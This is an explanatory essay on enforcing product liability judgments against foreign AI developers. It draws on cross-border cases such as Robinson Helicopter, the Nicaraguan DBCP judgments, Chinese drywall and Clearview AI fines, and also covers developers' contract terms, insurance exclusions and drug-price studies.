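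*Hubei Gezhouba Sanlian v. Robinson Helicopter* shows that an importing country's product liability judgment can be enforced against an American manufacturer in the United States. A Robinson helicopter crashed into the Yangtze in 1994. The Chinese owners sued in Los Angeles, but Robinson got the case halted by arguing that it belonged in China, and promised to abide by a Chinese judgment. The owners then sued in Hubei province, where Robinson did not appear and so lost its chance to dispute that the helicopter was defective. The Chinese court ruled against Robinson in 2004, and in 2009 a federal court in California ordered it to pay about $6.5 million, including interest. An appeals court upheld the order in 2011.

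The state acts do not cover taxes, fines or penalties. Courts look more at a payment's purpose than its name. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a €2 million French award for breaking a copyright order was not a penalty, because it went to the copyright owner and served as a private remedy. The acts also cover only judgments for money. If a German court ordered a developer to retrain its model, the patient would have to rely on a Californian judge's willingness to cooperate, and judges are much more reluctant to enforce such orders.

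### Recognition in China

Chinese courts enforce a foreign judgment only if a treaty requires it or the other country reciprocates. China has treaties on judgments with France, Italy, Spain and Brazil, among others, but not with the United States, Germany or the United Kingdom. Until recently, its courts usually demanded proof that the other country had enforced a Chinese judgment. In 2017, a court in Wuhan accepted the *Robinson* case as proof and became the first Chinese court to enforce an American money judgment on the basis of reciprocity.

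In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told lower courts that the reciprocity needed to enforce a foreign judgment could exist if the other country's law allowed Chinese judgments to be enforced. It also said they may refuse any part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. A law in force since 2024 requires an appropriate connection between the dispute and the foreign court, and courts can still refuse enforcement to protect China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

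The best-known cases under these rules concerned business debts. A German injury award against DeepSeek or Alibaba might well meet the formal tests, but either company could ask the Chinese court to refuse enforcement on public-interest grounds, and the Chinese government regards both as important to the country. A Chinese developer's expected payments for harm abroad are therefore probably lower than an American developer's for the same harm.

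### Nicaragua and the pesticide DBCP

DBCP killed worms that attack banana plants. American authorities restricted it after it was linked in 1977 to sterility in factory workers. Dow had made it since 1957, and Dole used it in Nicaragua until the Sandinista government, which came to power in 1979, took over Dole's farms.

In the 1990s thousands of workers from more than 23 countries sued in Texas. The companies persuaded the court to dismiss the cases in 1995 because the workers' own countries, including Nicaragua, had adequate courts. Nicaragua responded in 2000 with Special Law 364, which applied only to DBCP cases. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Denying Recognition of Judgment* describes its main provisions:

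- A worker who had been exposed to DBCP and was sterile benefited from an "irrefutable presumption" that DBCP was the cause.
- Each successful claimant received at least $125,000.
- Defendants had three days to answer a claim, and both sides had eight days to present evidence.
- Defendants had to deposit $100,000 before taking part, and about $15 million more to guarantee payment.
- Companies that did not pay the $100,000 had to submit to the American courts.

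By 2009 Nicaraguan courts had awarded more than $2 billion. The best-known American enforcement case, *Osorio v. Dole*, concerned $97 million for 150 workers, or about $647,000 each. The Florida judge refused to enforce the judgment on four independent grounds. The first was that the Nicaraguan court had no jurisdiction over Dole and Dow under Nicaraguan law, because they had not paid the deposit. The others were that the procedure violated due process, that the judgment conflicted with Florida's public policy, and that Nicaragua lacked impartial courts. In 2011 the appeals court agreed on the first three grounds and declined to adopt the fourth. A California judge had also found that lawyers, doctors and Nicaraguan judges, including the one who decided *Osorio*, had conspired to support false claims, but the Florida judge did not need to rule on that.

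Dole eventually paid some workers under a settlement that covered about 5,000 people in Nicaragua, Costa Rica and Honduras and ended 38 lawsuits, according to FreshFruitPortal's *Settlement terminates 38 DBCP cases against Dole*. The settlement also ended Nicaraguan judgments worth $901 million. Dole kept the settlement amount secret but said it would not materially affect its finances. According to CounterVortex's *Central America*, Dole would pay only after courts had dismissed every judgment and each worker had signed a release. Another 13,874 Nicaraguans with other lawyers got nothing from the settlement.

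A separate group of about 1,200 workers tried to collect in France. A Nicaraguan court had awarded them $805 million in 2006 against Shell, Dow and Occidental. Their lawyers say the companies then withdrew their assets from Nicaragua, according to The Tico Times' *French appeals court blocks DBCP payout to Nicaraguan banana workers* (2026). A French court refused enforcement in 2022 because it thought Nicaragua lacked jurisdiction. In February 2026 the Paris appeals court disagreed about jurisdiction but still refused enforcement because it considered the sums "exorbitant" for the harm. The workers have received nothing from this judgment, and their lawyers plan to appeal to France's highest court.

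None of this could have made DBCP safer, since Dow had stopped making it more than twenty years before Law 364. The case is more useful as a warning about legislation. Law 364 tried to make up for the decades workers had gone without a remedy, and each advantage it gave them became a reason for a foreign court to refuse enforcement. A California court would probably also refuse to enforce judgments under an AI statute that named a few foreign developers and barred them from disproving causation. Judgments under the EU's Product Liability Directive are much less likely to be refused on these grounds, because the directive covers manufacturers everywhere and lets them rebut its presumptions.

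### Chinese drywall

Between 2004 and 2006, American builders imported drywall, the plaster panels that line interior walls, from China because a housing boom and hurricanes had caused a shortage. Some of it gave off foul-smelling sulphurous gases that corroded wiring. Homeowners sued, and their cases went to one federal judge in New Orleans, Eldon Fallon. The two main manufacturers were Knauf Plasterboard Tianjin, which belonged to a German group, and Taishan Gypsum, which belonged to a Chinese state-linked group.

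Knauf began repairing houses in October 2010 and agreed to a wider settlement in December 2011. The settlement provided an uncapped fund to repair about 5,200 properties and up to $30 million for other losses (Insurance Journal, 2012). The homeowners' lawyer valued this and related settlements at $1.1 billion, most of it from Knauf. The parent group had 23,000 employees and sales of €5.6 billion in 2008 (Claims Journal, 2011). The group had the money to pay, and creditors could reach its businesses in the United States and Europe.

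Taishan at first ignored the lawsuits. In April 2010 Fallon ordered it to pay seven claimants $2.6 million, as Claims Journal's *Knauf, Plaintiffs Agree to Settlements in Chinese Drywall Cases* (2010) notes. Taishan then appeared in court to contest jurisdiction, lost on appeal in 2014, and failed to attend a hearing about its assets. Fallon held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Any of them that broke the ban would owe a quarter of its profits for the year. Taishan returned to the case in 2015 and paid the 2010 judgment.

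The larger claims were not resolved until January 2020, when Fallon approved a $248 million settlement. PR Newswire's *Chinese Drywall Litigation Settlement Advances With Court Approval* (2019) puts the class at more than 3,600 property owners, an average of about $69,000 each before lawyers' fees. In a Knauf case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana had put the cost of repairing one house at about $137,000. Some owners objected that the Taishan settlement did not cover their losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Final OK Given to $248 Million Chinese Drywall Settlement* (2020).

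So similar homeowners with similar walls waited about nine years longer and probably recovered a much smaller share of their losses because a different company had made their panels. The strength of particular claims may explain part of the difference. But Taishan paid only after the court threatened its affiliates' American business, and no Chinese court helped.

The effect on safety is hard to see. Most of the bad drywall had arrived before anybody sued, and imports fell when the housing boom ended. Congress also passed a law, signed in January 2013, that created labelling rules and a process for setting sulphur limits, so any later improvement may be due to regulation.

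### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, copies photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. European regulators ruled that this violated privacy law, ordered it to stop and fined it:

| Country | Fine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not showing that it had complied | October 2022 and April 2023 |
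| Netherlands | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations | September 2024 |

The privacy group noyb puts Clearview AI's EU fines at roughly €100 million and says the company ignored them. Clearview had paid none by October 2025, according to noyb's account in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no place of business or customers in the EU (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). It never appointed the EU representative that the law requires, and Greece failed to deliver its decision to the company, according to Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*. Italy tried to notify Clearview through the US Federal Trade Commission, and an official there hoped that an American judge might then enforce the fine,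 Biometric Update reports. However, the American acts on recognizing foreign judgments exclude fines.

Clearview contested only the British penalty. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on October 19, 2026 (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). One question is whether British privacy law applies to a company whose customers are foreign police forces. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It has stayed in business despite several such orders from EU countries because it has not obeyed them.

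The fines did not change how Clearview collects faces. Its database grew from about 20 billion images in 2022 to more than 60 billion in 2025. A lawsuit at home had more effect. To settle a case under an Illinois privacy law in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. In July 2026 an appeals court threw out a later American settlement, which lawyers had valued at more than $50 million. The court held that the trial judge should not have approved a deal with such meagre benefits before a representative of the nationwide class had signalled agreement, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. So Clearview's victims have had trouble getting money in its home country too.

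Fines for privacy violations, like these, are about the hardest foreign orders to collect in the United States. Compensation for a physical injury would be easier to collect. Clearview also had no European customers to lose, unlike the developers of the leading chatbots. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If the complaint succeeds, managers who travel to Europe could face prison. That might worry them more than a fine, since the company has no European bank account.

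### American laws against foreign judgments

A home country can also pass laws that block foreign judgments. The American SPEECH Act of 2010 does this for defamation. It followed an English libel case against Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York writer whose book had sold only a couple of dozen copies in England. Under the act, American courts may enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law. An American defendant can also ask a court at home to declare the judgment unenforceable without waiting for the plaintiff to try to enforce it.

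If the Australian mayor had sued OpenAI at home and won, this law would have applied when he tried to collect the judgment in California. Australian law favours claimants more than American law does, so he would have had to show that an American court would also have found OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT wrote about him.

Recent proposals go further. The PROTECT USA Act, a Senate bill of March 2025, would stop American courts from enforcing foreign judgments against companies it treats as important to the national interest, if the judgments are based on laws such as the EU's rules on abuses in supply chains. Wyoming's GRANITE Act, a 2026 bill, would let Americans sue foreign governments over censorship. Neither covers injuries from AI, but a similar bill that did would only need to list different judgments. British law has also barred the enforcement of foreign judgments for multiples of the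 actual loss since 1980, mainly in response to American competition law.

Courts can obstruct foreign orders without a new statute. After Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google in 2017 to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Google still had to obey it in Canada. Blocking laws have the same limit, because they protect a developer's property at home but not assets it holds abroad, such as a bank account in Frankfurt.

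### Shutting a developer out of the market

An importing country can avoid foreign courts by making payment a condition of doing business there. It can order internet providers and app stores to block a service, stop payments to the developer, or forbid public bodies from buying its products. Fallon used this kind of threat against Taishan, and Brazil used it to make X appoint a representative and pay its fines. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later with new privacy and age controls.

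A country's threat to block a developer that doesn't pay a judgment is only as strong as the developer's stake in that market. A developer that earns $50 million a year in the country would probably pay a single judgment of $200 million to stay, but it would do better to leave if it expected such a judgment every three years. A block would also hurt the country, because its hospitals and software companies would lose a model they depend on.

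Blocking also needs a legal basis. Ordinary injury law lets a victim claim money but not ask a court to close the defendant's service to everyone else, so the legislature would have to authorize blocking. It could require every developer above a certain size, domestic or foreign, to pay final judgments or be blocked. It could also require local insurance, so that money the courts could collect would be in place before anyone was hurt.

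Collecting a judgment abroad can be hard when there are many small suppliers, as there are for physical goods. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Unsafe and Unregulated Chinese Consumer Goods* concludes that firms in China selling directly to American homes are generally beyond the reach of American courts, and recommends that the Chinese shopping platforms they use be treated as distributors. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and most hosted services depend on a recognisable website or app, so a government knows whom to block. Some users will still get around a block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

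Open-weight models are much harder to shut out. If a developer gives its model away and sells nothing in the country, it has no local revenue to lose. The government can block the website that hosts the files, but it can't stop people from sharing copies they already have. It can forbid local companies to use the model, which may protect the public but takes nothing from the developer. If the developer also sells a hosted version there, the government can threaten that business instead.

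## What happens when liability falls on the local importer or deployer

A victim can often sue a local company instead of pursuing a developer abroad. If the patient in Cologne had used a German company's medical app that runs on an American model, she could collect from the company's German bank account. But the company can't retrain the model, so her lawsuit makes the model safer only if the company can put some pressure on the developer.

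### Making importers police their suppliers

Bamberger and Guzman argue in *Keeping Imports Safe* (2008) that holding local importers liable can make foreign products safer. They wrote after American companies had recalled almost 40 million Chinese-made toys and other children's items in a single year. A government, they point out, can make products safe by supervising production or by punishing bad outcomes with fines and lawsuits, but it largely can't supervise production abroad. The FDA can enter an American drug factory unannounced but has to schedule its visits to foreign ones. In 2006 it carried out 1,222 quality inspections in the United States, 32 in India and 15 in China, although India and China supplied about a fifth of finished generic and over-the-counter drugs.

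Punishing a foreign manufacturer is also hard, for the same reasons that any judgment is hard to collect abroad. So Bamberger and Guzman would penalise the companies that import and sell the product. They admit that these companies may not be to blame and are chosen "mostly by default", because the law can reach them. An importer that expects to be penalised for dangerous goods has a reason to inspect shipments, specify ingredients, buy from a better-regulated country or take over the factory. If it can't make a profit after paying for the harm, it will drop the product. Bamberger and Guzman count that as a success, provided the penalty matches the harm.

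Liability has to be strict, covering even dangers the importer didn't know about, because otherwise an importer could avoid liability by not asking about them. Many companies had not asked, including a Californian firm that sold ginger containing a banned pesticide when nobody knew where the ginger came from.

They also want higher penalties for imports than for domestic goods, because penalties on imported drugs have to take the place of inspection. Inspectors already keep domestic drugs fairly safe, so penalties on those drugs can add little safety.

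This second step doesn't carry over well to AI. Most importing countries have neither frontier developers nor inspectors to supervise them, so there is no domestic standard of supervision for a higher penalty to replace. Equal strict liability for everyone who sells an AI product would give local companies the same reason to police their suppliers.

### Trade law and other objections

Higher penalties for imports also look like protectionism. Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids countries from treating imports less favourably than similar domestic goods. Bamberger and Guzman imagine a foreign manufacturer that copies every American safety procedure. Its goods are as safe as American ones, but it pays a higher penalty whenever one fails. They accept that this higher penalty breaks the GATT rule.

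Bamberger and Guzman rely instead on an exception in Article XX(d) for measures "necessary" to secure compliance with lawful regulations. Trade judges weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. Bamberger and Guzman argue that safety is a very important goal and that the government has no other effective tool, as long as it uses the higher penalties only where foreign regulation and industry self-regulation fall short.

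The argument's weak point is its claim that governments have no other tool. A government could raise the penalties for domestic and imported goods alike, and if domestic goods are safer, their makers would rarely pay. The World Trade Organization had not ruled on the question when the paper was written. For a hosted model, the relevant treaty may be the one on services, which requires a country to treat foreign suppliers equally only in the sectors it has listed.

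Bamberger and Guzman discuss three practical objections:

- Some foreign countries supervise production as strictly as the United States does. Exempting them would mean judging every industry in every country, which they concede would be expensive.
- Many products come from several countries at once. They would apply the usual customs rules, which might count a product as Brazilian if, say, 35% of its value was added in Brazil. It is not obvious how to apply such a rule to a model that an American company trained and a German company adapted.
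- Importers could split themselves into many small companies with almost no assets. Bamberger and Guzman consider this perhaps the most serious problem, but reply that national distribution and familiar brands often require a large company. That is less true of software, since a handful of people can build an app on a foreign model and sell it to the whole country.

Allenbaugh (2007), a lawyer who worked with importers, wrote in *How Placing Increased Duties on U.S. Importers And Providing U.S. Government Assistance* that American importers already bore nearly all the risk. Retailers made them buy insurance and promise to cover any claims, while Chinese manufacturers typically had no insurance and refused to make such promises. If so, importers had a strong incentive to check their suppliers before 2007, but they still imported toys with lead paint.

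Bamberger and Guzman could answer that the penalties were still too low. But Allenbaugh also describes importers separated from the factory by several layers of trading companies. A higher penalty gives such an importer more reason to investigate, though the importer may still be unable to find out much.

### How the pressure can reach a developer

A deployer that has to pay for a model's mistakes can put pressure on the developer in several ways, and each needs something that may be missing:

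- An indemnity is a promise by the developer to cover claims against the deployer. The developer has to be willing to give one and able to honour it.
- A warranty is a promise about the model itself, for example that it will not recommend doses above a stated limit. It needs a standard precise enough for the deployer to prove a breach.
- In a recourse claim, the deployer compensates the victim and then sues the developer for its share. This needs a law that allows the claim, a court with power over the developer, and a contract that does not limit the amount.
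- The deployer can switch to a safer model, if there is one that does the job and the deployer can tell that it is safer.
- An audit lets the deployer, or an expert it trusts, examine the developer's safety work. The developer has to open its doors, and the auditor has to understand what is inside.
- An insurer can charge a deployer less for using a safer model. It must be willing to cover AI at all and able to tell good models from bad ones.

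Sometimes the threat of losing sales is enough to make manufacturers improve safety. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a product whose buyer may injure somebody else. If buyers can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule is to make only the buyers liable. Suppose a safety feature costs €30 and prevents €50 of expected harm. A buyer who would have to pay for that harm will spend €30 more to get the feature, so manufacturers compete to offer it.

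If the buyer's assets cover only 40% of the damages, the feature saves the buyer €20, so the buyer won't pay for it. Hay and Spier propose making the manufacturer pay the damages the buyer can't. The feature then saves the manufacturer €30 and the buyer €20, so their combined incentive to include it is the full €50.

For AI, the German company would be the buyer and the patient the injured third party. But the economic model assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is and that manufacturers compete fiercely. The company can test an AI model on a few thousand medical questions before choosing it, but this may not reveal a dangerous answer that occurs once in a million conversations.

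Hay and Spier also find a drawback to making manufacturers cover the shortfall. The price rises for everyone, and if careful customers are the most sensitive to price, they stop buying first. The manufacturer is then left with the customers who do the most harm.

### What developers' terms allow

Developers' standard contracts rule out most of the direct routes. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement for business customers. The January 2026 edition of OpenAI's agreement keeps the limit of 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms.

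| What happens | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues the deployer because the model's output infringes copyright | Anthropic pays, with exceptions | OpenAI pays, with exceptions |
| An injured person sues the deployer | The deployer pays | The deployer pays |
| An injured person sues the developer | The deployer reimburses Anthropic if the claim relates to its users' inputs or certain forbidden uses | The deployer reimburses OpenAI if the claim relates to the deployer's app |
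| The deployer claims its own losses from the developer | At most 12 months' fees, and no lost profits | At most 12 months' payments, and no lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

Suppose the German company pays Anthropic €40,000 a year and has to pay the patient €200,000. Anthropic's liability limit expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. The company could therefore probably recover at most €40,000 from Anthropic, and perhaps nothing, since the terms also exclude indirect losses. It would have to bring its claim before an arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law.

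The patient never agreed to these limits, so she could sue the developer for the full amount if its model was defective. But under its terms, OpenAI could then demand the money back from the German company, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to that demand. A law that lets victims sue the developer can therefore leave the deployer to pay in the end. Anthropic's version is narrower, but it defines inputs to include whatever a deployer's users submit. That includes a patient's question about her medicine, so Anthropic could at least argue that her claim relates to an input.

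Under EU law, the developer has to pay the damages if the deployer goes bankrupt, so it has more reason to worry about small customers than rich ones.

The warranties don't help much either. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, but otherwise both companies provide their services "as is". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that users are responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf.

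Deployers can pass losses on to their customers in the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Even the EU's product liability rules would not help such customers, because the rules don't cover lost money.

The copyright promises show that developers will take on a risk if enough customers insist. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all introduced or widened such promises in 2023, when lawsuits by authors and artists had made businesses nervous about using generative AI. The promises also come with safety conditions. OpenAI, for example, withdraws its protection if the customer switched off or ignored the relevant filters. A developer could offer to cover injuries on similar conditions, but neither company's standard terms do so.

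### Small deployers and closed models

A large bank can negotiate better terms than these because a developer might lose millions if the bank went elsewhere. A five-person software company in Cologne accepts the terms as written. If it leaves, the developer loses €40,000 a year and may never learn why it left.

The company also cannot look inside the model. Both developers forbid customers to reverse engineer their models. OpenAI will send customers an independent audit report once a year, but the audit covers the security of its systems, not whether the model gives sound medical advice. The company has limited control over what it sells, because the developer can update the service.

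The local deployer of a medical app can still reduce the risk to patients by blocking questions about doses, having a pharmacist check the answers, or sending users to a doctor. Liability gives it good reason to do these things, and they may protect patients better than a small change to the model would. But each company has to set up these safeguards for itself, while a fix by the developer would reach every app that uses the model.

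Competition among developers gives deployers a little bargaining power. Several developers sell models of similar ability, and a company that uses them through an API can often switch without rebuilding its product. If many small deployers had the same evidence about which model was safer, together they might influence a developer that would ignore any one of them.

### Chinese open-weight models in American products

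A deployer that uses an open-weight model may have no supplier to pressure. American companies have adopted several Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

Suppose an Airbnb guest reports a smell of gas, and an agent running on a downloaded copy of Qwen tells him to go back to bed. If he is injured, he can sue Airbnb, which has plenty of money. Airbnb would have little chance of recovering any of it from Alibaba:

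- Many Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software without warranties and disclaims liability for damage. The licence gives Airbnb permission to use the model and almost nothing else.
- Airbnb could try a recourse claim under American product law. It would be in much the same position as the Taiwanese tube maker that tried to bring Asahi into a Californian court, and if it won, it might have to collect in China.
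- Airbnb pays nothing for a downloaded copy, so it has no payments to withhold. Alibaba would lose some prestige if Airbnb changed models, and perhaps some future cloud business.

Airbnb has one advantage over the company in Cologne because it holds a copy of the model that nobody else can change. It can test that copy as much as it likes, train it further or surround it with filters. Cursor's maker, for example, did a great deal of further training on Kimi. Liability can therefore make a deployer's copy of an open-weight model safer even when the developer never hears about the lawsuit. People who use the original elsewhere don't benefit unless the deployer publishes its changes.

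This works for companies with machine-learning engineers. A small company that downloads a model because it is free probably has none. It may also have too little money to compensate victims, and the developer is very hard for them to reach. The importing country could require such companies to carry insurance, so that victims at least get paid.

### Why polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

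*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) provides some evidence of what a supplier does when its customers cannot pay damages and victims sue the supplier instead. The evidence comes from American companies that supplied materials for medical implants.

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants for the jaw joint. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek faced many lawsuits and went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from all the implants combined. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

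Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mostly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

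In their 2019 working paper, Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had separate problems. They estimate that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. Implant patenting also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the decline happened because patients lost faith in implants. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall noticeably.

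A simple model in the working paper shows why a supplier might leave instead of charging more. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of polymer is 1, and the share of makers that buy at price p is 1 − p. If each unit brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l, it chooses p to maximise

(p − l)(1 − p)

and the best price is (1 + l)/2. With no liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the makers buy. With l at 0.4, the price is 0.7 and 30% buy. Once l reaches 1, no price that anyone will pay covers the cost, and the supplier leaves. Five cents of polymer could not cover DuPont's legal bills at any plausible price.

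Indemnities from implant makers would have given suppliers little protection either, because many of the makers were small enough to go bankrupt, as Vitek did. Negotiating with each maker would also have cost suppliers more than the business was worth, and after 1990 the two sides could hardly have agreed on how large the risk was.

Making a safer polymer would not have solved the problem. DuPont sold a general-purpose material, and Vitek chose to use it in jaw implants. Implants brought polymer suppliers only 0.005% as much revenue as their other markets, too little to fund much research. Since DuPont was sued even though it won its trials, a better material might not have prevented the lawsuits.

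In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. The working paper estimates that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but it doesn't subtract the harm from injuries that some of them might have caused. Earlier studies found that liability increases innovation on average, so the implant case is probably an exception due to its particular circumstances.

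Galasso and Luo think AI could be another such case, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that build on it are small. DuPont used to tell implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they should rely on their own medical judgment. OpenAI already tells its customers something similar about diagnosis.

But OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, and medicine is a much larger part of its potential market than implants were of DuPont's. A wrong dose comes directly from the model, whereas the polymer was one ingredient in somebody else's design. The developer can train the model to give better answers, which would benefit most of its other customers. Developers therefore seem more likely to withdraw from a risky use in a small country than from medicine altogether. An exemption like the 1998 one would make less sense for AI,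 because it would protect the company best able to fix the model.

### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance could give small deployers some of the influence over developers that they lack. An insurer with thousands of customers could learn which models lead to claims and charge higher premiums to deployers that use them. So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third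 applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create content or responses, so it includes a medical chatbot.

The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an absolute exclusion of AI-related claims from policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. The exclusion applies even when a company fails to notice that material from someone else was made with AI.

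By July 2026 more insurers were asking American regulators for permission to use the ISO exclusions, but nobody knew how many had put them into policies. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover. The exclusions are also reaching importing countries. An Australian trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, found that commercial insurers had gone from "discussing to implementing" them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a study that found most policies still don't mention AI, which leaves deployers and insurers to argue about each claim.

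An exclusion can hurt the victim as well as the deployer. If the five-person company in Cologne loses its cover, a €200,000 judgment may bankrupt it, and a company that expects bankruptcy either way has less reason to look for a safer model. A larger company without cover might instead press the developer for an indemnity, or decide not to use AI for risky work.

Some insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI liability. Cowbell announced a policy in November for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The law firm Fenwick compares this with insurance against hacking, a risk that insurers first covered without mentioning it, then excluded, and later covered in dedicated policies.

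A few of the newer companies require tests before they offer cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, has AI agents audited against its own safety standard. Armilla, a Canadian firm, assesses how well a model performs and arranges cover that can pay out if the performance later drops. These tests mostly concern the deployer's finished product. They put pressure on the developer only if the choice of model affects the deployer's premium or ability to get cover. With a downloaded model, the insurer can test the exact copy the deployer runs without the developer's help.

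## Whether liability changes the product or only its price: imported medicines

A manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries can make its product safer, or leave it unchanged and add the expected payments to the price. Medicines help to separate these responses because companies sell the same molecule in many countries with different liability rules. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx in more than 80 countries and withdrew it from all of them in September 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Three years later it set up a $4.85 billion fund for American patients who had suffered either. A New Jersey court refused to hear claims from British patients, few of whom received compensation.

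### One pill, two prices

In *Products Liability and Prescription Drug Prices in Canada and the United States*, Manning (1996) compared the prices of identical drugs in the two countries. American courts were much more generous to injured patients. The American price was 69% higher on average, and 43% higher for the median drug.

Manning estimated how much of each drug's price gap was associated with its history of lawsuits and with measures of its risk, and then predicted the gaps without those effects. The average gap fell to 36% and the median to 33%. On average, a drug that cost $100 in Canada cost $169 in the United States, and about $33 of the difference was associated with liability.

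A small group of drugs accounts for most of this. In the original data, 26 drugs cost more than twice as much in the United States as in Canada, but only five did after the adjustment. The published version, Manning (1997), puts the reduction at about half for the average and a third for the median. Both versions suggest that American patients bear the cost of American liability through higher drug prices, which Klerman's defence of local lawsuits requires to be true.

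A rival explanation is that Canada restrains drug prices and the United States mostly does not. *Bargaining and International Reference Pricing in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Dubois, Gandhi and Vasserman, 2022) describes Canadian prices as negotiated between companies and the government. A Cato Institute article adds that in the 1990s Canada limited price increases on existing patented drugs to the rate of inflation, and kept 94% of new ones from costing more than the drugs already on sale. Suppose lawsuits mostly concern powerful new drugs with few substitutes. Companies can charge a lot for those in the United States but not in Canada, so drugs with many lawsuits would show large price gaps even if the lawsuits cost nothing.

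Lybecker and Watkins (2014), in *Liability risk in the pharmaceutical industry*, made a similar comparison for 77 brand-name drugs sold in the United States and the United Kingdom, using manufacturers' prices before wholesalers and pharmacies add their markups. They measured liability risk by each drug's litigation history, how often plaintiffs won, and whether the drug was a controlled substance. They conclude that liability explains "a portion" of the price difference. This agrees with Manning's result but has a similar weakness, since the British government also bargains over prices. The controlled-substance measure is doubtful too, because drugs that people abuse differ from other drugs in ways besides legal risk.

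The price effect may also have been specific to an earlier period. Garber (2013) reviewed the research on drug lawsuits in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* and found that almost all the plausible examples of higher prices or lost products came from before 1990, although lawsuits with thousands of claimants continued long afterwards.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a higher price can improve buyers' decisions if it reflects a product's dangers, though legal costs may push it too high. These price comparisons cannot show whether liability made drugs safer, because the pills sold in both countries are identical. If American lawsuits had made a drug safer, Canadians would have got the safer drug too, at a lower price. To find an effect on safety, researchers have to look at what happens when the law changes.

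### What happened when vaccine makers stopped being sued

The United States made such a change in October 1988, when a compensation fund replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines. Patients have to apply to the fund before they can sue. They need to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The fund presumes causation if an official table lists the injury for that vaccine and the injury appeared within a set time. A tax on each dose pays for the awards.

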